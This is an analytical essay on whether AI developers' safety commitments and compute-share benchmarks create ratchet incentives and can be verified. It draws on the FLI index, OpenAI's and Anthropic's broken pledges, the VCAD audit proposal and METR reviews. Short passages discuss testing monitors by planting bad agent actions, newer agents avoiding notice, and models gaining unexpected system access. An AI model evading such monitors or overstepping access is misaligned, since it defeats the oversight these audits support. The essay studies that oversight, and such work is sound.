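A developer can face a rising standard even if no regulator sets one. If people judge its safety work by what it did last year, their expectation is the benchmark. Weitzman's formula then applies, with λ measuring how quickly they revise that expectation. Nobody announces this λ, so the developer has to guess it.

A developer may also lose more reputation from a fall in its safety share than it gains from a rise. Suppose people expect the developer to match last year's share, and each point below that hurts its reputation twice as much as a point above helps. A developer that adds a point for one year gains b, then loses 2b when its share returns to normal. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth about 1.8b today, so the developer would do better without the temporary increase. A permanent increase would bring a gain of b once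 and no later loss. This asymmetry therefore discourages temporary experiments more than lasting increases.

Several groups could impose such a penalty. Staff can leave, and Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) cites a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's long-term risk staff had left within months. Job candidates can choose a rival, legislators can demand explanations, and investors can sell their shares, although some investors would prefer less spending on safety. Graders and journalists supply the comparisons that the other groups rely on. Apart from the compute share Anthropic has published, all these groups have little to compare except grades and promises.

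### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies about twice a year. Independent experts review evidence about each company from public documents and a survey, then grade the company from A to F in six areas. The areas include risk assessment, harm already done, and preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Institute averages the grades, counting an A as 4 and a C as 2.

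The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* used 35 indicators and eight reviewers. The July 2026 edition kept those indicators and added two, on serious incidents and military use. It had seven reviewers, one of them new, and included the French company Mistral for the first time.

| | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Rank, December 2025 | Rank, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
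| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 6 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | 5 | 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | 8 | 6 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | 9 |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, and the average score fell from 1.56 to 1.39.

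Reviewers grade against absolute standards, not a company's earlier conduct. A company that earns a B can keep it by doing equally well next time, so λ is formally zero and the grading itself gives companies no reason to hold back. But the July edition also prints each company's previous grade, with arrows for changes, and lists Meta's rise and xAI's fall among its main findings. Readers who follow the arrows are judging companies against their past grades.

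The ranks can mislead readers in another way. Alibaba Cloud climbed from eighth place to sixth even though its score fell, because xAI and DeepSeek fell further.

Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient in applying a fixed scale. In risk assessment, all three Chinese companies dropped from a D or D+ to an F. They may have disclosed less about their newest models, or the reviewers may have come to expect more. The changes among the top companies are too small to interpret. OpenAI's overall score fell by only 0.03, which is how much a company's score would fall if one of five reviewers in a single area graded it a full grade lower than a predecessor did. The July edition is also inconsistent about whether OpenAI's grade changed, because its table shows a drop from C+ to C while its text still gives the company a C+.

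Some of the larger changes partly reflect disclosure. Meta answered the survey in July but not in December, and its biggest gain was in information sharing. xAI answered in December but not in July and lost a full grade in information sharing, though reviewers also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company can raise its score slightly just by responding.

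### OpenAI's 20%

A public promise with a number in it should bind a company more tightly than a grade, because anyone can check the result against the number. OpenAI seemed to make such a promise to its superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment*, where it pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never learned how to calculate that amount. One source told Kahn that the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI revised its compute budgets every quarter, and the team also had to ask for extra chips between budgets. The sources said the team had depended on Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to argue for its share, and that getting compute became harder after he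 fell out with chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. One source thought the team had been short of compute from the start.

The team never got its 20%. According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, it got 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If that percentage refers to the compute secured by July 2023, it would have been consistent with the loosest reading of the promise, provided that OpenAI delivered the rest by 2027. Instead, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

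Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and they emphasized testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones. That is a reason to use compute differently, but it doesn't explain why the company had promised 20% of it for theoretical work.

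Five senators then asked OpenAI, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. OpenAI answered that it would still devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The next day, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

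This version was much easier to keep. In 2023 OpenAI had said its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT was separate from the new superalignment effort. Once that work counted too, the company could get closer to 20% by relabelling existing work. The senators had made this easier by asking about "research on AI safety" in general, which was not what OpenAI had promised.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

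Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Keeping that commitment could be more expensive than compute.

Anthropic had already loosened a smaller commitment. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a model under its third level of safeguards, although it had promised in its 2023 policy to fully define the fourth level first. Anthropic replied that this policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

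In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In its review of the old policy, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic said the policy had improved its safeguards, led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and helped bring such frameworks into state law. But the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had acted slowly. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for replacing them with published goals.

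The critics reply that people had relied on the promise, so breaking it makes the next promise harder to believe, whether or not the old policy was wise. thezvi's post makes this argument, though it also credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break its word. Oliver Habryka, another critic quoted there, called the old policy unworkable but still wanted the company held accountable.

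One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet between December and July, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and its overall lead over OpenAI grew slightly. The reviewers praised the framework's detailed definitions and provisions for outside review, which may explain the better grade. Even so, if a company can withdraw its most demanding promise and get a better grade, the grades aren't creating much of a ratchet.

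Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should promise less. Anthropic drew headlines for giving up a pledge to pause that several competitors had never made, and a company that never makes such a pledge can't break it. If there is a ratchet effect here, it may affect what developers are willing to promise before it affects how much safety work they do.

### When rivals lower the standard

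A developer can also relax its standards by comparing itself with rivals. Anthropic's previous policy already allowed it to weaken its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge that risk and press the US government to act. According to thezvi, the new policy goes further, since Anthropic is now willing to reach such a level first unless other developers have explicitly committed to hold back.

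The July Index describes similar retreats at other companies. Its reviewers found that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause, and that Meta had also backslid.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines the reasoning behind these clauses. If a dangerous model with weak safeguards is already available, anyone who wants to misuse AI can use that one, so a second such model seems to add little danger. The analysis supports measuring added risk in general but raises doubts about this use of it. A company can't easily test how capable a rival's model is or how good its safeguards are, and it has an obvious interest in finding the rival's safeguards worse than its own.

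Some risks also grow with the number of users, regardless of which company acted first. If a small company releases a chatbot that gives dangerous health advice, and a company with a hundred times as many users copies its weak safeguards, far more people will get that advice.

The analysis describes two ways such clauses could erode standards across the industry. If one company dropped its safeguards, all the others could be released from theirs at once. Standards could also slip so gradually that nobody objects. For example, if each new model may carry 2% more risk than the riskiest comparable model on the market, the permitted risk could be 22% higher after ten releases, even though no company added more than 2% at a time.

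These clauses let the least careful competitor set the standard, unlike Japan's Top Runner programme, which bases it on the best product. They also weaken the case against benchmarks based on a company's own past, which at least don't fall when a rival behaves badly.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also raise standards. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and uses the market to make rivals adopt it. He tells people who accept a job because of such a practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media.

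In this account, a developer is rewarded for being ahead of its rivals rather than for improving on its own past results. That should weaken the ratchet effect, because a developer that hides what it can do also gives up recruits it could have attracted. But a developer can also do less than last year and keep the reward, as long as it stays ahead of its rivals.

The evidence is mixed. Safety frameworks spread after Anthropic published the first one, and CA23, though highly critical of the company, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that it has probably improved some competitors' practices. By July 2026, however, four of the nine companies in the Index still had no framework. Amodei's story about recruits benefits his own company, and as the blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, candidates may praise a practice just because they think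 Anthropic wants to hear it.

The stronger criticism starts from Amodei's concession that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices, and that the best of those practices are still woefully inadequate. If that is right, every developer could improve on its own record each year while the overall danger grew.

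In autumn 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and OpenAI followed. This shows the appeal of the race between developers, but also its limits. According to thezvi, neither company has fully delivered, because both want to protect their intellectual property.

### A six-week delay

In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The company wanted to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if progress was unsatisfactory.

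Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment, which makes it easier to end later without seeming to break a promise.

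Critics questioned how much the delay would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction. But in his group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because research continues in the meantime. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Amodei himself acknowledged that smaller-scale research would offset part of the delay.

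WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working at double speed that made no progress for six weeks would still achieve 77% more in a year than it had the year before.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can tell when training starts. In its October share prospectus, the company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month and listed the decision among the risks. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors rewarded caution, but they clearly didn't punish it.

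The transfer of staff matters more to the ratchet argument than the delay does. A company that expected to be held to its own record would hesitate to move more than 100 people in public, because journalists will notice if they go back. Anthropic moved them anyway, perhaps because it cares about the work, or about looking responsible so soon after its stock market debut, more than it fears next year's comparison. It may also expect the comparison to be mild, and its experience since February gives it good reason to.

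Critics like Lifland don't raise their demands in response to Anthropic's improvements either. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and he would presumably have thought so whatever Anthropic did in November. Such a high standard may be discouraging, but it doesn't penalise developers for improving.

Informal expectations have so far fallen more than they have risen. They have held best for publishing safety frameworks, which takes relatively little effort and which California now requires of the largest developers. They did not hold when keeping a promise meant giving up a fifth of a company's compute or letting rivals get ahead. None of these cases is evidence that a developer did less safety work to keep expectations low, although a company that did so would be unlikely to disclose it. Anthropic's new safety staff will be a better test, because by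 late 2027 the company will have to keep them in safety work or explain why it moved them back.

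## What can be verified about safety spending and compute

In late 2027, Anthropic will know how many of the people it moved into safety work are still doing it, but outsiders will have to rely on what the company tells them. A regulator that rewards or fines companies needs figures it can check.

Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if the people involved can see it, and verifiable if an outside party can establish it well enough to support a reward or a penalty. The researchers on OpenAI's superalignment team could observe that they were short of chips, but a court would have struggled to verify that the company was behind on its promise, because nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It is much easier to verify that a developer has published a safety framework, since anyone can look it up.

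A figure is auditable if an independent checker, given access, could trace it back to records and correct it. A research team's chip-hours for last month are auditable as long as the developer logs which jobs ran on which chips. They become verifiable only when the developer opens that log to a checker whose findings a regulator will accept.

### How much compute a developer has

Total compute is the easiest figure to check, because it leaves traces outside the company in electricity use, chip sales and cloud contracts. Epoch AI bases its estimates on these traces. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity was 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI divides each year's added power among Nvidia's chips according to what Nvidia was selling at the time, then converts the result into H100 equivalents, a unit based on the rated speed of one widely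 used Nvidia chip.

This method gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the going rental price of chips, gives 1.64 million, which is good agreement for a single date.

The two methods agree less well on growth. For the end of 2024, the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method gives 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold during 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. If a regulator had limited growth to fourfold, OpenAI would have exceeded the limit by the power method but stayed well within it by the spending method. A year-on-year benchmark needs an estimate for each year, and an error in either one distorts the comparison.

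Anthropic's computing capacity is harder to measure. Epoch AI's main source for the 2025 figure is a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or the two figures may cover different things.

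Epoch AI estimates that a developer's compute total could change by 10 to 25% depending on whether it includes the chips that cloud partners use to run the developer's models. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounting, which differs between them. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue. OpenAI used to receive a fifth of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosted, but has received none since renegotiating in April 2026. Under a rule that counted compute according to who earns from it, a new contract could change a developer's total even if the same chips kept running the same models.

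An auditor who could read the contracts could verify developers' compute much more accurately than Epoch AI can from outside. Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the auditor could compare each developer's records with its suppliers' bills. Google DeepMind gets its compute from its parent company, so its records and its supplier's would come from the same corporate group.

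Bills from a company's known compute suppliers can't show that it has no other suppliers. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore gives auditors the job of checking both that the compute they can see is divided as the company claims and that the company isn't using any other compute.

### How the compute is divided

On 17 November 2026, a week after Lifland's essay, Dean and Larsen published a procedure for VCAD. It starts with a log of every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and data, and it links each job to the AI agent that started it and to any jobs that job started. Without those links, an auditor would soon lose track of research that agents launch by themselves.

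The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its capacity sat idle, for example because new racks were not yet running. People and AI classifiers sort the capacity that was used into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result as often as every two weeks, with the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as not improving capabilities. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be chosen. If mislabelled projects made up 10% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. At 2%, the chance would be 45% for one sample and 91% across four fortnightly samples. Someone would still have to recognise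 the mislabelled project from its description.

Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. The auditor can't rely on the chips' own records. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that even advanced chips such as the H100 have no built-in sealed log, and that whoever controls the machine can alter its usage counters. The auditor therefore has to compare the developer's log with records that the developer doesn't control.

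Some customers have agreements that prevent the company from keeping their data, so an auditor can count the chip-hours used to serve those customers but can't see what the customers used them for.

The proposal relies partly on fear of the consequences of lying. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to move as soon as possible from California's safety frameworks to financial filings or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect that a chief executive who has to vouch for the figures would order a good deal of internal checking. They accept that executives could still deceive the auditor, staff could deceive the executives, and classifications could drift in the company's favour without anyone deliberately lying.

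### Which work counts as safety

Even with a perfect log, someone would still have to decide what counts toward the safety share. Dean and Larsen illustrate their disclosure with an imaginary company, shown first as it might operate today and then after it has moved compute away from capabilities research to slow its progress.

| Use of compute | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
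| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers (models that check for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Before the reallocation, a regulator could truthfully report at least three safety shares for this company.

| Definition of the safety share | Before | After |
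|---|---|---|
| Other research, as a share of all compute | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, as a share of the two research categories | 5.9% | 37% |
| Other research plus classifiers, as a share of all compute | 8% | 22% |

A company that could choose its definition of safety compute each year could raise its reported share from 4% to 8% without reallocating any compute. Keeping the same definition every year prevents this, but each definition still has its own distortions.

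In the example, other research's share of research compute rises more than sixfold, from 5.9% to 37%, although the compute it uses less than triples. The rest of the increase comes from the fall in total research compute. If the company had cut capabilities research to 19% and left other research at 4%, the share would still have risen to 17%. A regulator who wants slower capabilities research might be happy to reward that, but one who wants more safety research would be rewarding the company for work it hadn't done.

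Counting classifiers creates a different distortion. They account for half of the rise from 8% to 22%, even though each conversation gets about as much checking as before. Their share of all compute rises from 4% to 11% mainly because the company serves more customers and so has more conversations to check. Classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does, both before and after the reallocation.

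"Other research" isn't quite the same as safety research either. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful to customers and less likely to do something dangerous that nobody asked for. Dean and Larsen would count all of that compute as capabilities research. Anthropic's rule leaves room to count mixed work as safety research if it mainly serves safety, so the same log could produce a lower safety share under VCAD than under Anthropic's rule.

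The strict rule suits a proposal meant to slow capabilities, because it makes capabilities research harder to disguise. If a safety benchmark used the same rule, a developer would get credit only for safety research that did nothing for its products, and might neglect methods that make models both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a precise definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

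Outsiders who try to classify developers' research themselves face worse problems. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, had an AI model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling steeply at Anthropic. Readers soon pointed out that Finke had missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another commenter raised the more basic objection that leading developers seldom publish the research that improves their best models, so nobody can calculate safety's share of all their research from their publications.

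### A 6% error and a one-point improvement

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could withstand a company with a strong motive to cheat. They argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. (This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's safety share, which is also 6%.) We would need to know what the 6% is a percentage of to judge whether it is accurate enough for a year-on-year benchmark.

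If the 6% error is a share of all the company's compute, it is larger than the imaginary company's entire budget for other research. A reported 4% could mean anything from 0% to 10%. An improvement of one percentage point would be impossible to confirm, and even a very large one would be doubtful. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, calls for developers to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the ECI, an index of AI capabilities. The post bases the 25% on the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that goes to safety. A company that went from 4% to 25% in three equal yearly steps would add seven percentage points a year. After the first step it would report 11%, which could mean anything from 5% to 17%, and that overlaps with the previous year's range of 0% to 10%.

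If the error is 6% of the reported figure, a reported 4% means the true figure is between 3.8% and 4.2%, and a reported 5% means it is between 4.7% and 5.3%. These ranges don't overlap, so the auditor could easily confirm a one-point improvement.

The first meaning is more likely because Dean and Larsen want to know whether a company has cut its capabilities research, so the error that matters to them is the fraction of its compute that the company could misreport. In their example, compute that improves capabilities, including customer use that feeds into training, falls from 66% of the total to 20%. An error of six percentage points could not hide a fall that large. VCAD might therefore be accurate enough to verify a drastic slowdown but far too inaccurate to tell whether a developer had met last year's safety share. The 6% is also a rough estimate. Dean and Larsen published the proposal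 quickly and say they are not very confident in its details.

If a developer's method overstates its safety share by two percentage points every year, the year-on-year change is still right because the errors cancel. But a developer under pressure has no reason to keep its errors constant. It can classify borderline work more generously in a bad year than in a good one.

### Whether the work reduces risk

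Even if an auditor confirms every chip-hour and agrees with every classification, the regulator learns only how much safety work the developer did, not whether it did any good. A thousand chip-hours might uncover a dangerous flaw or repeat a test whose result was already known.

Counting finished work instead of chip-hours doesn't remove the difficulty. According to UA.News, Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. An auditor could check that number against the company's records. To judge how much safer this work made Anthropic, the auditor would also need to know how serious the flaws were, how many remain and whether an attacker would have found them.

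Some results are easier to test, such as how well a developer's monitor catches bad behaviour by an AI agent. An evaluator can plant examples among the agent's actions and count how many the monitor catches. If it caught 80% last year and catches 90% of the same kinds of example this year, it has improved at catching those. It may still miss behaviour that nobody thought to plant, and a newer agent may be better at avoiding notice. The chance of a catastrophe depends on such unknowns, so an outside party can usually only judge whether the developer has made a good case that the risk is low.

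METR has done such reviews for Anthropic several times. Its review of one section of the company's February 2026 risk report shows how this kind of judgement differs from an audit. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey, a mistake that anyone with the survey responses could confirm. METR also thought that the survey had too few participants and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. These further criticisms are expert opinions, and another expert might weigh the same problems differently.

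METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. A regulator would find it hard to penalize Anthropic for reaching the right answer on evidence that its reviewer found too weak.

### What outside evaluators have seen

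Evaluators' access has depended on what developers agree to show them. For its 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. In 2026 it got much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The data included training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The summary doesn't mention the share of compute used for safety. Anthropic kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld information in a few other cases.

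After about 11 weeks of access to internal data, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. Outsiders could not have determined this. METR was much less certain about the size of the acceleration. It estimated that the speed of progress had roughly doubled, but considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate plausible. As it received more detailed information, METR also changed its mind several times about what might slow the company down, so with a shorter review it might have settled on one of its earlier answers.

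The public can't repeat the analysis. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted and say which findings depended on the redacted material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

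That is a serious reason for secrecy, but an audit can be useful even if the developer doesn't publish everything. Investors rely on audited accounts without seeing the ledgers. However, accountants work to common standards, so a reader knows roughly what an auditor's approval means. There are no agreed standards yet for classifying AI research.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated how much development was speeding up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public report would have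 had little chance of discovering the understatement.

More outside checking is due soon under the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have a committee of independent directors review their compliance by the January date.

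The auditors are to "monitor model safety", and the planned controls cover, for example, whether models gain access to systems in unexpected ways. None of the milestones concerns compute or spending, so an auditor could do everything the timetable requires without seeing how a company divides its chips. The companies will also choose their own auditors. METR, by contrast, takes no payment from the developers it evaluates, although they give it access to their models and free use of them. Amodei has called for a law that would place independent assessors inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, to check whether the companies follow their safety rules. Assessors with that access could read the compute logs if the law made that part of their job.

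## Whether the ratchet survives when the figures cannot be verified

The ratchet effect described so far assumes that a developer can report more safety work only by doing more. Without that assumption, the problem may seem to disappear, because a developer no longer has to hold back real work to keep its benchmark low. A developer that wants an easy benchmark next year can report a low share while doing as much safety work as it likes. One that wants credit this year can report a high share, then a higher one next time if the benchmark rises. The regulator also learns nothing from the reports about what safety work costs the developer, so it has no basis for tightening the terms.

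The objection is correct when false reporting has no downside for the developer. It usually has some, though, and then the ratchet can weaken the incentive for real work as much as it does when the figures can be verified.

### When a false report costs nothing

The developer in the earlier example would devote 6% of its research compute to safety with no scheme and 11% under a fixed benchmark. If it can inflate its figure without effort or penalty, it will report the highest share that anyone will believe, whatever it actually does. An extra percentage point of real safety work then adds nothing to its reward, so it stays at 6%. The ratchet can't weaken an incentive that is already zero, so a moving benchmark leads to the same 6%.

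A regulator who understood this would ignore the reports. In the two-lab example, high-cost lab B could claim a 20% share as easily as low-cost lab A, so the claim wouldn't help the regulator tell them apart.

Governments have not always been so sceptical. The worst case on record is China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's 1958 campaign to industrialise the country rapidly. Local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) recounts how the record claim for rice rose from about 24 tonnes a hectare to about 450 in under two months. All 22 provinces in its data overstated their 1958 grain output, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

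The central government knew that some of this was invented. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture allowed for local exaggeration and still put the national harvest at 425 million tonnes, with 375 million as the worst case. The official figure is now 200 million, and An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, suspect that even this is closer to a guess than an estimate. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly how much reports are inflated, not just that they are. Beijing had closed the grain markets and controlled the newspapers from which it might have learned this.

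The state then demanded grain based on these reports. According to An and colleagues, it took 46 million tonnes from the countryside in 1957 and 64 million in 1959, although the 1959 harvest was 15% smaller than 1958's. The grain left for each person in rural areas fell from 273 kg to 193 kg. In one county in Henan, officials reported a harvest of 239,280 tonnes when the true figure was 88,392, and set the levy at 75,500, which was 32% of the reported harvest and 85% of the real one. Between 16 and 30 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961.

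Hungry farmers also grew less the next year. An and colleagues attributed over 80% of the collapse in output to excessive levies and the diversion of labour and land from farming. Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward*, the later published version, lowered the share to 61%.

Economists disagree about how far false reports explain the delay in famine relief. Some blame a levy system that was too rigid to respond to a bad harvest. Fan and colleagues answer that levies did follow harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They also find that as early as 1959, provincial officials, who controlled how much grain to sell back to peasants, sold more back where the famine was worse. Central officials in Beijing, who controlled transfers between provinces, didn't favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. One would expect this pattern if provincial officials knew about the famine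 and central officials did not, although it is indirect evidence about what anyone knew.

In this case levies rose with officials' claims, but officials raised their claims anyway, so there was no ratchet effect. They had an immediate reason to do so, because Mao's party removed officials who urged caution, and peasants bore most of the burden of the levy. A chief executive who expects to leave in two years could likewise report a flattering figure and let a successor deal with the benchmark.

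A safety benchmark is less dangerous than a grain levy because a developer can meet a higher minimum with another false report, whereas officials had to hand over actual grain. The danger would return if a regulator made developers hand over real resources based on their reported figures, for example by requiring each to give government testers a fifth of its claimed safety compute. A developer that claimed to use 30% of its compute for safety but actually used 6% would then have to hand over all of its safety compute.

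### When a false point costs a quarter as much as a real one

Most false reports take some effort, and larger overstatements take more. A developer that wants to overstate its safety share might start by relabelling a few borderline projects, which takes little more than a meeting. To go further, it has to relabel projects that plainly have nothing to do with safety, or leave experiments out of its logs, and more of its staff have to keep quiet.

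A developer can also understate its total compute instead of exaggerating its safety work. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010), a study of accounting fraud by Soviet managers, mentions a cotton farm in Uzbekistan that raised its reported yield by growing part of the crop on undeclared land. Similarly, a developer that uses 6 of its 100 units of compute for safety could hide 25 units of capability research and report a safety share of 8% instead of 6%.

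Suppose faking a given number of points costs a quarter as much as doing the work, and both costs grow with the square of the number of points. Under a fixed benchmark, the developer in the example adds 5 real points and 20 false ones, because at a quarter of the cost it can fake four times as many before the next point costs more than it earns. It reports a share of 31% when the true share is 11%.

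If the benchmark is instead purely year-on-year and the discount rate is 10%, Weitzman's formula implies that each reported point, true or false, keeps only about 9% of its value to the developer. The developer then adds 0.45 real points and 1.8 false ones, so it reports 8.3% when the true share is 6.5%.

| Cost of faking, compared with real work | Fixed benchmark | Pure year-on-year benchmark | Real part of the reported increase |
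|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5 real, 20 false | 0.45 real, 1.8 false | 20% |
| The same | 5 real, 5 false | 0.45 real, 0.45 false | 50% |
| Four times | 5 real, 1.25 false | 0.45 real, 0.11 false | 80% |

The ratchet reduces real work and false reporting in the same proportion, and the cost of faking determines the ratio between them. Better verification raises that cost and moves the developer down the table, but the pure year-on-year benchmark still removes 91% of the extra real work in every row. The objection therefore fails whenever the cost of faking rises steadily with its scale.

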